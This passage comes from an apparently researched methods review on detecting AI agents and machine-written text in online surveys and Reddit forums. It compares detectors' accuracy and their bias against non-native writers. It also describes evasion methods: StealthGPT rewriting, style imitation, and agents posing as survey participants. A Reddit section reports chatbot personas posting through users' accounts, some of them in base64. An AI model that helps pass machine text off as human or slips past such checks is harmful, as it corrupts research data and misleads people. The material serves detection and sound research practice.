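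Xu and Malkin therefore recommend leaving paste enabled and recording it. They suspect that blocking paste would work better on other platforms, and Prolific's guide reports that Veselovsky and colleagues nearly halved AI use by combining blocking with instructions shown as an image. But people who use screen readers can't read instructions shown that way. A researcher who blocks pasting can still log the attempts, as Rilla and colleagues did in their main study.

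Precautions like these also make studies hard to compare. Westwood and Samuel Frederick used typing speed and pasting to estimate AI use on one platform. Rothschild and colleagues objected that nothing indicated they had first taken the usual steps to discourage AI use, so their rate was probably higher than a typical researcher would see. A published rate means little unless the study also reports what participants were told and whether they could paste.

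### Prolific's test of its own checks

Prolific offers researchers two automated checks based partly on process data, one for AI agents and one for people who use a chatbot to answer open questions. Gordon compared the agent check with six other methods, using 125 runs by five agents and 125 people from Prolific (124 according to Retraction Watch).

| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
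|---|---|---|
| Prolific's agent check | 100% | 0% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| reCAPTCHA, threshold 0.9 | 96% | 7% |
| Three visual traps | 100% | 29% |
| Reverse shibboleths | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% |

The company was testing its own product, and outsiders could not inspect it. The mouse-tracking result is easier to interpret because Gordon describes how people and agents differed. People made an average of 85 mouse movements per page, while most agents made 6 to 10 and moved more directly. He warns that the right cut-off depends on the survey's length and layout, so a researcher would need to calibrate it with participants known to be human.

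Later figures from Prolific support the claim that the agent check rarely flags people. A check with a false positive rate of about 2% could still produce no false positives in a test with 125 people. But Prolific says it has since checked more than a million submissions and flagged 0.04% of them. If nearly all the submissions came from people, the false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.04%. These figures don't show how many agents the check missed.

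The check for chatbot use tracks more than 15 behaviours, including pasting and window switching. Gordon reports a false positive rate of 0.6% and a precision of 98.7%, so 98.7% of the answers it flagged involved AI. Precision falls as AI use becomes rarer. If only 10 of 1,000 people use a chatbot and the check catches 9, it will also wrongly flag about 6 of the others, and its precision will be 60%. Gordon does not give the true positive rate, which a researcher would need to estimate how many AI-assisted answers remain.

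Prolific advises researchers against adding their own typing-speed checks, because these wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. It also recommends putting one question on each page, so that researchers can link the recorded behaviour to a particular answer, and turning off the check for chatbot use when a task requires participants to look things up.

### Why odd response times do not establish bots

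Researchers have also used the timing of individual key presses to look for machines. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) examined the response times of 39 Prolific participants in a standard attention experiment. In such experiments, most of a person's response times are usually short, with a tail of slow ones. The times also usually vary more in conditions where the person is slower on average, and each tends to resemble the one before.

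The team simulated bots by drawing each response time independently from a bell curve, which produces none of these features. Several participants' response times resembled the simulated ones in some respects, and the team suggested that these participants might be bots. It called for routine screening of all response-time data collected online, including published datasets.

But the simulation was only a guess at how a bot would behave, and real people can produce unusual times too. If 5% of ordinary people look odd on any one measure, 39 people and three measures should produce about six odd results even with no bots. The suspicious signs did not all occur in the same participants. The team took this to mean that bots might vary in sophistication, but ordinary human variation would also produce this pattern.

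In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) reanalysed the data and compared them with data from a similar task that people had completed offline. He concluded that the concerns were unfounded, and the original team accepted that its measures could not establish that bots were present. Chetverikov also argued that building a bot for a particular task would cost more than the bot earned. That argument now looks weaker, because the original team's *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* presents videos of bots built by prompting alone completing three typical experiments. Agents can therefore take part in such studies, but there is still no good evidence that they took part in the original one. Survey researchers who find strangely regular timing need the same kind of comparison with known humans before they attribute it to a machine.

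### Retyping and agents that type

Typing records can detect AI agents very well, at least for now. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, the most effective of the 12 tests looked for very fast or evenly timed typing, too few keystrokes and unusual pasting. It flagged every completed run by commercial agents with simple instructions and none of the 211 people tested in person. It was less reliable when a person helped the agent, catching 63% of runs with OpenAI's Atlas and 93% with Manus.

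Whether an AI agent can be detected depends on how it enters text. In Xu and Malkin's tests, Perplexity's agent triggered paste events, while Claude's triggered neither paste events nor ordinary keyboard events. The researchers could detect both because an answer that appears without any keystrokes is suspicious. An update to either product could change this, and agents that type more like people would be harder to detect.

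The same typing test flagged 1.5% of Prolific respondents, well below the 8% and 9% in the studies of pasted answers. The surveys, their dates and their aims differed. The typing test was meant to detect agents and, according to the paper, may miss people who use a language model to improve their own answers.

Paste records do not show when someone reads a chatbot's answer and types it out. Xu and Malkin doubt that many people do this, because it saves no time, but respondents who are unsure what to say may do it to avoid thinking. People tend to pause and revise less when copying a text than when composing one, which can reveal copying in a long essay, but survey answers are usually too short for this. In one of Xu and Malkin's open questions, the median answer from participants they did not suspect was 12 words long.

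Comparing paste rates between heavy and light chatbot users is still worthwhile, because a large difference is an early warning that chatbots have contaminated one group's answers more than the other's. Similar rates are less informative, because heavy users may paste no more often than light users but consult a chatbot on their phones far more, and the survey page would record those answers as ordinary typing.

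## Detecting machine-written text

When a survey respondent reads a chatbot's answer off her phone and types it in, the researcher has little evidence of it except the text. Forum posts and most testimonials also come with no record of how they were entered. Detectors look for signs of machine authorship in the text. The best ones now make few mistakes on passages of several hundred words written entirely by a person or entirely by a chatbot. But survey answers are usually far shorter, and many mix human and chatbot writing.

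### Probabilities, classifiers and readers

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), the text so far is "President", and the model gives "Joe" a probability of 37%, "Biden" 24% and "Donald" 11%. A researcher can run the same calculation on a text of unknown origin to see how probable each of its words was. People often choose improbable words because they want to express a particular thought, while chatbots tend to choose probable ones.

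The simplest detectors average these probabilities over the whole text. But some passages are predictable whoever writes them, so a high average can be misleading. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, dealt with this by comparing each word with the alternatives at the same point in the text. Their score is:

d = (L − μ) / σ

To get L, the detector adds up the logarithms of each word's probability, given the words before it. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the totals it would get by drawing a random word at each position according to the model's probabilities. The score therefore measures how much more predictable the actual words are than those random draws. In tests by Bao and colleagues, human texts typically scored close to 0 and machine texts about 3. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, the method caught 80% of ChatGPT's.

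Fast-DetectGPT can use a freely available model to check a text, so it does not need access to the chatbot that may have written it. It is also about 340 times faster than its predecessor, DetectGPT, which had to produce and score around a hundred rewrites of every passage. *FIBER* (2026), a detector that combines several kinds of evidence, still uses the Fast-DetectGPT score as its main signal.

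Other detectors are classifiers, which are neural networks trained to separate texts labelled as human or machine. Two commercial products, Pangram and Originality.ai, work this way. A third, GPTZero, relies on how surprising the words are and how much that surprise varies through the text. Bao and colleagues note that classifiers do very well on the kinds of text they were trained on but are less accurate on unfamiliar subjects and text from new models. A classifier trained on essays and articles may therefore do worse on a two-line survey answer.

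Some people are also good at spotting machine text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired annotators to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles were machine-written. The majority vote of five annotators who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article, even though some of the machine articles had been paraphrased or altered to seem human. The annotators relied heavily on particular words, but also noticed subtler features that are hard for software to assess. Readers did much worse in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, which asked them to sort texts into five degrees of AI involvement. They were right 19% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

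A researcher who wants research assistants to judge whether open-ended answers are machine-written should choose people who use chatbots a lot, and test them first on answers of known origin. She should also hide from them which group each respondent belongs to. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites an experiment in which labelling a passage as AI or human changed people's evaluation of it more than the text itself did. An assistant who knows that a respondent is a heavy chatbot user may be swayed in a similar way.

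### Why short texts are hard

Detection is much more reliable on longer texts. Suppose that at every point in a text, a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. A chatbot that always picks the most probable word gets a Fast-DetectGPT score of 1.3 after four words and 3.2 after 25. Someone choosing words at random with those probabilities would also pick the most probable word four times in a row 24% of the time, so the four-word text is weak evidence that a chatbot wrote it. The chance of doing so 25 times in a row is about one in 7,500. For a writer with constant habits, the score grows with the square root of the number of words, so doubling the score requires a text four times as long.

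Real survey answers are often closer to four words than to 25. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) used three surveys from before 2020. The median respondent wrote a total of 26 words across six open questions in a survey of PhD students, 9 words across seven questions in a survey about researchers' use of social media, and 45 words across ten questions in a survey about mental health in the technology industry. Some answers contain no evidence of whether a model was used. For example, a model told to polish one respondent's answer, "no.", returned "No."

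Short texts can cause false positives as well as misses. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. They had excluded posts under 1,000 characters, OpenAI's recommended minimum, but the detector still flagged shorter posts more often than longer ones. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, suggests a minimum of 300 words. That would rule out nearly every survey answer. Xu and Malkin point out that detectors have repeatedly proved unreliable even on longer texts.

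### How well the commercial detectors do

The doubts about longer texts come partly from tests of older tools. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and a free detector called RoBERTa on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. They also had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and at a similar length.

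The table shows the results for the commercial detectors. The first figure in each cell is the share of human passages that the detector wrongly flagged. The second is the highest share of machine passages that it missed for any of the four models.

| Kind of text | Average length of human passages | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% / 0.5% | 1.7% / 1.6% | 2.4% / 5.0% |
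| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 0.8% / 2.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% | 1.0% / 7.0% |
| Blogs | 199 words | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.1% | 0.5% / 4.5% |
| News | 460 words | 0.1% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 1.7% |
| Résumés | 790 words | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Novels | 967 words | 0% / 0% | 0.3% / 0.6% | 0.5% / 3.2% |

These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each detector and genre that best separated human from machine-written text in these same passages. A researcher with new texts would have to set the threshold in advance. Even with thresholds chosen this way, the free detector was close to useless, wrongly flagging 31% to 78% of human passages depending on the genre.

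About 160 of the human passages had fewer than 50 words, which makes them the closest match to survey answers. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of these as machine-written in any genre. It missed at most 7% of the machine versions, except in news, where it missed 22% of those by Claude Opus 4 (apparently two of nine). Outside news, GPTZero missed up to 20%. Originality.ai rejected some passages as too short.

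Jabarian and Imas also examined how well the detectors work when the false positive rate is capped at 0.5%. Pangram missed fewer than 0.5% of the passages from each model, Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%, and the other two missed nearly all of them. Jabarian and Imas concluded that only Pangram could meet such a cap without losing its ability to detect AI text.

GPTZero narrowly exceeded the cap on false positives. At every threshold Jabarian and Imas tried, it wrongly flagged about 0.7% of human passages, or about 14 when the cap allowed 10, and it could get below the cap only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, it missed at most 3% of machine passages. The detectors differed more clearly when they put the machine passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites AI text to evade detection. Pangram then missed at most 5% in any genre, Originality.ai up to 21% and GPTZero up to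 77%.

Screening is also cheap. Pangram charged an average of $0.0016 for a passage of under 50 words, so checking a thousand short answers would cost about $1.60.

### Imitating a particular writer

In 2026, Epoch AI tested the same three commercial products on text from newer models and found a weakness that does not appear with plain AI text. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from a prompt of a few words. They wrote another 297 after reading five samples of an author's work and being told to copy the style.

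| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

The detectors did worst on scientific writing, where they missed between 24% and 29% of the imitations. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "Mixed" as a miss because a machine had written the whole passage. Counting "Mixed" verdicts as detections would lower Pangram's overall miss rate to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%.

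The perfect scores on human text are encouraging, but a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.6% would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 495 passages. The test is therefore too small to confirm that a detector's false positive rate stays below a cap of 0.5%, especially since each author contributed five passages.

Someone filling in a survey for a dollar is unlikely to give a chatbot five samples of their writing to imitate. Imitation is a bigger concern with forum posts and testimonials, because frequent posters have plenty of samples and may want the chatbot to sound like them. Epoch AI did not test other ways of evading detection, such as editing by hand. Companies can update their detectors without notice, so researchers should also record which version they used and when.

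### Detection in real surveys

Wang and colleagues created machine versions of the human answers from their three surveys in three ways. For revision, a model polished a respondent's own answer, with instructions to preserve its meaning. For full generation, a model answered from the question alone. For agentic completion, an AI agent received a description of a real respondent, including the person's writing style, level of English and usual answer length, and filled in the whole survey as that person. A final step removed typical signs of AI writing.

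They then tried six detectors, including Fast-DetectGPT but none of the commercial products. The table gives the AUROC of the best detector in each case, where 0.5 is chance. The agent's row averages the best results for the four sets of instructions it was given.

| Use of AI | PhD students | Social media | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full generation | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Revision | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
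| Agentic completion | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Even these figures overstate what a researcher could expect, because she would not know in advance which detector would do best on her survey. One trained classifier, RADAR, had an AUROC of 0.25 on fully generated answers to the PhD survey, so it usually scored the human answers as more machine-like. Pangram might have done better than the six detectors, but its results on reviews and news don't establish that.

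Wang and colleagues then judged each respondent's answers as a set instead of one at a time. They used four clues: the length of the shortest answer, how much the answers vary in length, how closely the answers match the wording and subject of the questions, and how many questions the respondent answered. In the PhD survey, the median person's shortest answer was 2 words long, compared with 6 for the agent, and people's answers varied in length about twice as much as the agent's.

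The method needs only five respondents from the same survey who are known to be human. For each clue, it finds the median among these people and their median distance from it. Suppose their shortest answers have 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 words. The median is 2 and the median distance from it is 1, so a respondent whose shortest answer has 6 words scores (6 − 2)/1 = 4 on this clue. The respondent's final score is the highest of the four clue scores rather than their average, so an agent cannot avoid detection by disguising only one or two of its habits.

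This raised the mean AUROC for agentic completion from 0.61 to 0.75. It beat the best existing detector in 11 of 12 combinations of survey and instructions. The exception was the social media survey when the agent was told both to skip questions and to keep some answers short.

The improvement depends on having several open questions. With half of them, the mean AUROC fell to 0.66, and with a quarter it fell to 0.61. Using known humans from a different survey lowered the mean to 0.65, because normal behaviour varies between questionnaires. The largest gain came from the mental health survey, where the median person answered 2 of the 10 questions and the agent answered all 10 unless told to skip some. Many of those questions asked about conversations not everyone has had. This clue would probably be much weaker in a survey that hid irrelevant questions.

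### When most of the flags are wrong

Despite its AUROC of 0.75, the method caught only 27.7% of the agents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of people, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors. In a survey of 1,000 respondents, 5% of whom are machines, it would flag about 14 of the 50 machines and 48 of the 950 people, so fewer than one in four flags would be correct.

If the researcher deletes every flagged respondent, she removes 48 people and leaves 36 machines among the remaining 938 respondents. The machine share falls only from 5% to 3.8%. A stricter threshold, which wrongly flags 1% of people, catches 15.5% of the machines. She would then flag about 10 people and 8 machines, which is fairer to the people but leaves 42 machines in the data.

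Flagging only the respondents with the highest scores still catches many people. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, when 5% of respondents were machines, about three of the ten highest scorers were machines on average. When half were machines, nearly seven were. They recommend using the scores to select answers for a person to review, not to exclude respondents or refuse to pay them. The flags can also help estimate how many answers are machine-written, but only after correcting for both error rates.

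A better detector that caught 95% of machines and wrongly flagged 0.5% of people would flag about 48 machines and 5 people in the same survey. Pangram achieved rates like these on long passages of plain AI text, so automatic screening may be reasonable for a study that collects essays, but there is no comparable evidence for answers of a few words.

### People who write like machines

False positives do more harm when they mostly affect certain groups of people. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as machine-written, compared with 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91, and all seven flagged the same 18.

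The likely cause is that people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of common words, which language models can easily predict. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate dropped to 12%. When it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate for those essays rose to 57%. These changes nearly reversed the original results, so a non-native writer could avoid suspicion by having a chatbot rewrite their work.

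The newer commercial detectors do much better on these essays. Pangram reports no false positives on them, and says that GPTZero reports a rate of 1.1%, with another 6.6% of the essays labelled as possibly AI. But these are the companies' own figures, and the essays have been public since 2023, so developers have had years to make sure their products classify them correctly.

The problem persists elsewhere. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 study in which sixteen systems flagged essays by English learners more often. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 free detectors on about 105,000 documents that non-native writers had submitted to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and Fast-DetectGPT's was 25%. Professional human editing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. The study used a threshold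 of 0.5 for every detector and included no machine texts, so a rate of 0% could come from a detector that hardly ever flags anything. It also had no native writers for comparison. Still, it shows that a free detector with its default settings can be wrong about nearly every non-native writer in a sample.

Detectors can also misjudge other groups' writing. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) found that a free detector called Desklib recognised 77% of English learners' essays as human, compared with 85% of other students' essays. It recognised only 12% of sentences in Gen Z slang as human, compared with 41% of their standard English equivalents. Chambers and Kelley limited each post to its first 300 words and found that the 2019 detector flagged 1.7% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.2% from general forums. Comparing detector scores between online communities is therefore risky,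 since the scores may differ simply because the communities write differently.

Wang and colleagues' method ignores vocabulary and did not show the usual bias against non-native speakers. In the PhD survey, it flagged 0.6% of non-native speakers and 2.4% of native speakers, partly because the non-native speakers wrote shorter answers that were less closely tied to the questions. The flag rates still differed between groups, so a researcher would need to check them in her own sample.

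People who have picked up a chatbot's way of writing are the most important group for a study of chatbot influence. Someone who reads chatbot prose for hours a day may start to use its characteristic words and sentence patterns in their own writing. A detector could then flag their survey answers more often than a light user's, even if neither person used AI for the survey.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Park and colleagues found that professional editing changed most detectors' scores less in documents from 2023 onwards than in earlier ones, perhaps because the originals were already closer to the edited style. The writers' own style may have changed, or they may have had chatbots polish their drafts before sending them in.

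The usual tests of detectors cannot show whether heavy chatbot users are wrongly flagged more often than light users, because the tests use old human writing. Jabarian and Imas used writing from before 2020, as did Wang and colleagues, and Epoch AI used writing from before 2022, since anything later might be machine-written. Their false positive rates therefore describe people who had never used a modern chatbot. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of light users and 4% of heavy users. In a survey with 500 of each and no machine-written answers, it would flag about 5 light users and 20 heavy users, and the researcher could easily conclude that heavy users cheat four times as often. To find each group's false positive rate, she would have to collect new writing from both groups under supervision and run the detector on it.

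### Polished text and what its author believes

Most detectors give a single verdict or score for a whole text, but a text can be partly human. The writer may have had a chatbot correct the grammar, rewrite a rough draft, expand some notes or supply one paragraph. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that most detectors struggle when people and AI write an essay together. Classifying each sentence separately is also difficult. Basu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zeng and colleagues in which detectors struggled when people edited some of a machine's sentences or mixed them with their own, because authorship switched rapidly and short segments offered few clues to style.

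AI polishing alone can trigger a detector. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, discuss a study of letters to scientific journals. A detector classified 97% to 100% of the letters as human before ChatGPT polished them, but flagged 75% to 85% as AI-generated afterward. In the surveys of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, even the best detectors separated polished answers from the originals only moderately well. The letters were probably much longer than the survey answers, which gave the detector more text to analyze. Jabarian and Imas say that detectors cannot yet tell at which stage of writing someone used AI.

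Even a detector that could do this would not show whether a polished answer still matches what its author believes. The mental health survey asked what employers could do to improve support, and one respondent wrote only "Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder". The model that revised this answer wrote that he had been diagnosed with the condition. This may well be true, since he mentioned having OCD elsewhere in the survey, but he had not said it in that answer, and the model had not seen the others. The same respondent wrote in another answer that a colleague was suffering from depression and had asked him for advice. The model reworded this answer too, but kept its meaning. A detector might flag both revisions or neither, and its score would not show that only one of them added a claim.

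Even better detection software could not establish whether a text reflects its submitter's beliefs, because the text alone doesn't contain that information. Suppose two people submit the same paragraph arguing that chatbots have feelings. One explained her view to a chatbot at length, then checked and corrected its draft. The other pasted in the question and submitted the reply without reading it. A detector that uses only the text must give both submissions the same score, although the paragraph is good evidence of the first person's beliefs and almost no evidence of the second's. Text that looks human-written can also mislead, since a chatbot's light correction can reverse the meaning of a sentence while leaving the rest of the author's wording intact.

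To find out what a respondent meant, a researcher needs something besides the finished answer, such as the person's first draft, the instructions they gave the chatbot or a short follow-up conversation. Deleting every polished answer would remove many people who hold a clear opinion and used a chatbot only to put it into good English. A survey could instead let respondents use a chatbot for wording and ask those who do to submit their own rough version too. Some would make up the rough version afterwards, but the researcher could compare the two texts for the others.

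## Using forum posts as evidence

Researchers who download forum posts usually have only the finished text, whereas survey researchers can ask respondents for a first draft or a follow-up conversation. Forums are still valuable because people with unusual attachments to chatbots gather there in larger numbers than a random survey would reach, and some write about things they hide from their families.

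Most of this research uses Reddit, a website divided into topic forums called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". Members post under usernames, and others comment on the posts and vote them up or down.

### A forum for people with AI partners

Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analysed 1,506 posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum with more than 27,000 members for people in relationships with chatbots. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to classify each post under 19 headings, such as the benefits and harms it mentioned and how far the writer treated the chatbot as a person. Claude classified 25.4% of the posts as describing a clear net benefit to the writer's life and 3.0% as describing a clear net harm. It labelled 12.2% as mentioning reduced loneliness and 9.5% as mentioning emotional dependency or addiction.

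Pataranutaporn and colleagues address chatbot-written posts only by reporting the forum's rule that posts outside certain threads must be at least 95% human-written. They didn't run a detector or otherwise check whether members followed the rule, and they don't mention machine-written posts among the study's limitations.

The rule probably keeps out many posts that are entirely machine-written, but moderators have no way to measure 95%. Some posts also openly include a chatbot's words. One member announces a new relationship with an AI called Rodrick and adds, "I'll just let him introduce himself." Introductions of partners make up about a sixth of the posts, though the paper doesn't say how many include text by the partner. Claude read each post as a whole, so it could have counted Rodrick's affectionate words as evidence of the member's own attachment.

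Other posts are ambiguous. One member wrote of AI companions, "They're something else—different, yes, but deeply significant in their own right." ChatGPT often writes like this, but a person who has talked to it every day for a year might too.

Machine-written posts are unlikely to explain the main result by themselves. The percentages correspond to about 380 posts that reported a benefit and 45 that reported harm. Suppose chatbots wrote 150 of the 1,506 posts and all 150 reported a benefit. About 230 human reports of benefit would remain, which is about five times the number of reports of harm.

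Selection is a bigger problem. Reddit's interface gave the researchers only top-ranked posts, and members of a supportive forum are likely to vote for happy stories. People whose relationships went badly may have left. The figures also count posts rather than people, and they often depend on what a post leaves out. The paper's overview describes 72.1% of users as single, but this figure includes every post that didn't mention a human partner. When the researchers had a second model sort the same posts, it agreed only moderately with Claude's labels, with an average correlation of about 0.5 on the headings that allowed a single answer.

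For a study of whether users think chatbots are conscious, the most important rule on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is its ban on discussing AI sentience. The moderators say the subject tends to derail conversations. A researcher who counted claims of consciousness there would find few, whatever the members believed. Members may make such claims elsewhere. *Gendered Pathways in AI Companionship* (Coppolillo and Ferrara, 2026) traced the posting histories of about 3,000 of the forum's most active members and found that r/ArtificialSentience ranked second, behind r/ChatGPT, among the forums they took up afterward.

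### Accounts that speak for an AI

Some accounts in forums about AI sentience post little except AI text. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes looking through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit, for users who promoted AI "personas", which are characters that chatbots adopt and keep up across conversations. Lopez collected the cases by hand and gives no counts, so the essay describes a pattern but doesn't show how common it is.

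The pattern started around April 2025, when the user reported having "awakened" ChatGPT. In May, the user posted an introduction on behalf of the chatbot's persona, with a short preamble by the human and then a long manifesto in which the persona declared itself conscious. Posts about the user's earlier interests then tapered off. Soon the chatbot wrote most of nearly every comment, and by June or July some users no longer wrote or even signed the messages. In August, when OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o, many users began returning to their old subjects and writing more of their comments themselves.

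A researcher can infer a good deal about behaviour from such an account. The user let a chatbot speak through it for months, gave up other subjects, and often carried on after moderators had shut down the posts. This took some effort, so the user probably cared about the project. But the researcher can't tell whether the user believed the persona was conscious, half believed it, or simply enjoyed writing science fiction with a machine.

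The manifesto's claims about consciousness don't establish what the poster believes, because the chatbot wrote them. The preamble, which the poster wrote, is better evidence. According to Lopez, people who shared a persona's grand theories were often humble about them, saying that the theory only "might" be important and that they knew little about the subject. A researcher who coded the whole post would record a confident believer, even though the only sentences written by a human expressed doubt.

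In one case, the users may not have known what their accounts were posting, because two personas switched to base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. Lopez had to decode the messages to read them. Similar manifestos are also not independent opinions, because users passed around "seed" prompts designed to bring out this kind of persona. When Lopez tried a few on a newer version of ChatGPT, they worked about half the time. A hundred people could post nearly the same theory of consciousness because they had pasted in similar prompts.

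A reader objected that Lopez argues that personas feed their users' delusions but hardly describes what the users believe. The reader compared the essay to a study of Christianity that examines the Bible's style and churchgoers' habits but never mentions what Christians believe. Lopez replied that most of these users take the personas' ideas at least somewhat seriously and feel hopeful and important because of them. Lopez had left out individual delusions partly to avoid psychoanalysing strangers or exposing them to hostility. The reply is an informed impression from reading a great many of these accounts, not a measurement.

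The return to old interests in August is hard to interpret for the same reason. Users who had stopped believing in their personas would have gone back to posting about other things, but so might users who still believed and had lost the model that wrote their posts.

### Counting machine-written comments

Accounts like these are easy to spot, but in most forums any machine-written comments are scattered among human ones. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, tried to count them in 51 popular subreddits. They collected 38 million comments from January 2022 to December 2024 and scored them with Fast-DetectGPT. To limit false positives, they kept only comments of at least 250 tokens (somewhat under 200 words) and counted one as machine-written only if the detector gave a probability of at least 0.99.

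The detector flagged little text as machine-written in most forums and months. The highest monthly share was 8.46%, in r/teenagers in February 2023. The share reached 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.33% in r/askscience that July, but never exceeded 1.28% in r/politics. On average, no more than about 2% of users had posted any flagged comments, and the detector flagged between 10% and 40% of what those users wrote.

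The true shares were probably higher. The length rule removed about three quarters of the comments, and the study doesn't show how many of those came from chatbots. The threshold was so strict that lowering it from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled the count. Many comments that a person drafted and a chatbot polished would also have gone undetected.

La Cava and colleagues therefore call their estimate very conservative, and it is best read as a lower bound. In r/teenagers, though, even the lower bound is doubtful, because the detector flagged comments posted before ChatGPT existed, including at least 50 from April 2022. The researchers suspect that early text generators wrote these comments, but they also describe them as repetitive and having little punctuation. A teenager who types the same phrase over and over also produces very predictable text, so false positives are at least as likely an explanation.

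The figures also stop in December 2024, when r/MyBoyfriendIsAI was just getting started and the personas that Lopez describes had not yet spread. They can't show how much of the text in either kind of forum is machine-written today.

La Cava and colleagues compared the votes for flagged and unflagged comments in 102 combinations of forum and month. They found no consistent difference in 76 of these, but the flagged comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26. They didn't match comments by topic or by the author's popularity, so AI writing may not be why the flagged comments scored higher. Even so, a sample of only top-ranked posts may contain a higher share of machine text than the forum as a whole.

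### Comparing forums without labelling posts

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, used a detector without deciding who wrote any particular post. They tested whether people stopped asking strangers for advice once ChatGPT could answer their questions. They compared 26 advice forums, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby forums, such as r/knitting, over the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's release. Relative to the hobby forums, posts to the advice forums rose by 5.1%, and the 95% confidence interval excluded a fall of more than 3.4%. An earlier study of Reddit had reported a fall of 8.3%.

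But machine-written posts might have replaced human ones and hidden a fall in human posting. At the bottom of the confidence interval, the advice forums had 96.6% of the posts they would otherwise have had. If machines had written 5.1% of those, human posts would have been 91.7% of the expected number (0.966 × 0.949), a fall of 8.3%. The result would therefore be in doubt if the machine-written share had grown by at least 5.1 percentage points more in advice forums than in hobby forums.

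To find out, Ibrahim and Zaki sampled up to 100 posts a month from each forum in two periods, January 2021 to November 2022 and January 2024 to November 2025. They scored 274,411 posts with Fast-DetectGPT, leaving out any under 200 characters, and calculated each forum's average score in each period. The average fell by 0.102 units in advice forums and by 0.155 in hobby forums. The estimate is the difference between the two changes:

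−0.102 − (−0.155) = +0.053

This subtraction removes any constant bias in the detector. For example, if many members of a forum write in a second language, the detector may score their posts too high, but it does so in both periods, so the error cancels out.

A rise of 0.053 in a forum's average score is hard to interpret without converting it into a share of machine-written posts. Ibrahim and Zaki took 300 real posts from before ChatGPT and had four language models write new posts for the same titles. GPT-4o's posts scored 2.48 units higher than the human posts on average, so if GPT-4o wrote a fraction f of a forum's posts, the forum's average would rise by 2.48 × f. A rise of 0.053 implies a share of 0.053 / 2.48, or 2.1%. Posts by the least detectable model, GLM-5.2, scored only 1.56 units higher than human posts, which implies a share of 3.4%. The estimates for all four models are below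 the 5.1 percentage points needed to overturn the result.

The margin is fairly narrow, though. If all the machine text resembled GPT-4o's, the confidence interval would run from 0.2 to 4.1 points. The interval extends past 5.1 for each of the other three models and reaches 6.5 for GLM-5.2. When the researchers used only posts of at least 500 characters, the estimates rose to between 3.5 and 5.6 points. Machine-written posts probably didn't hide a fall of 8.3%, but the detector's results don't rule it out.

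Changes in post length could also have distorted the comparison. The share of posts long enough to score rose from 54% to 75% in advice forums and from 21% to 42% in hobby forums, so the later samples contained a different mix of posts. When Ibrahim and Zaki recalculated the averages as if each forum had kept its earlier mix of lengths, the estimate rose only slightly, from 0.053 to 0.055.

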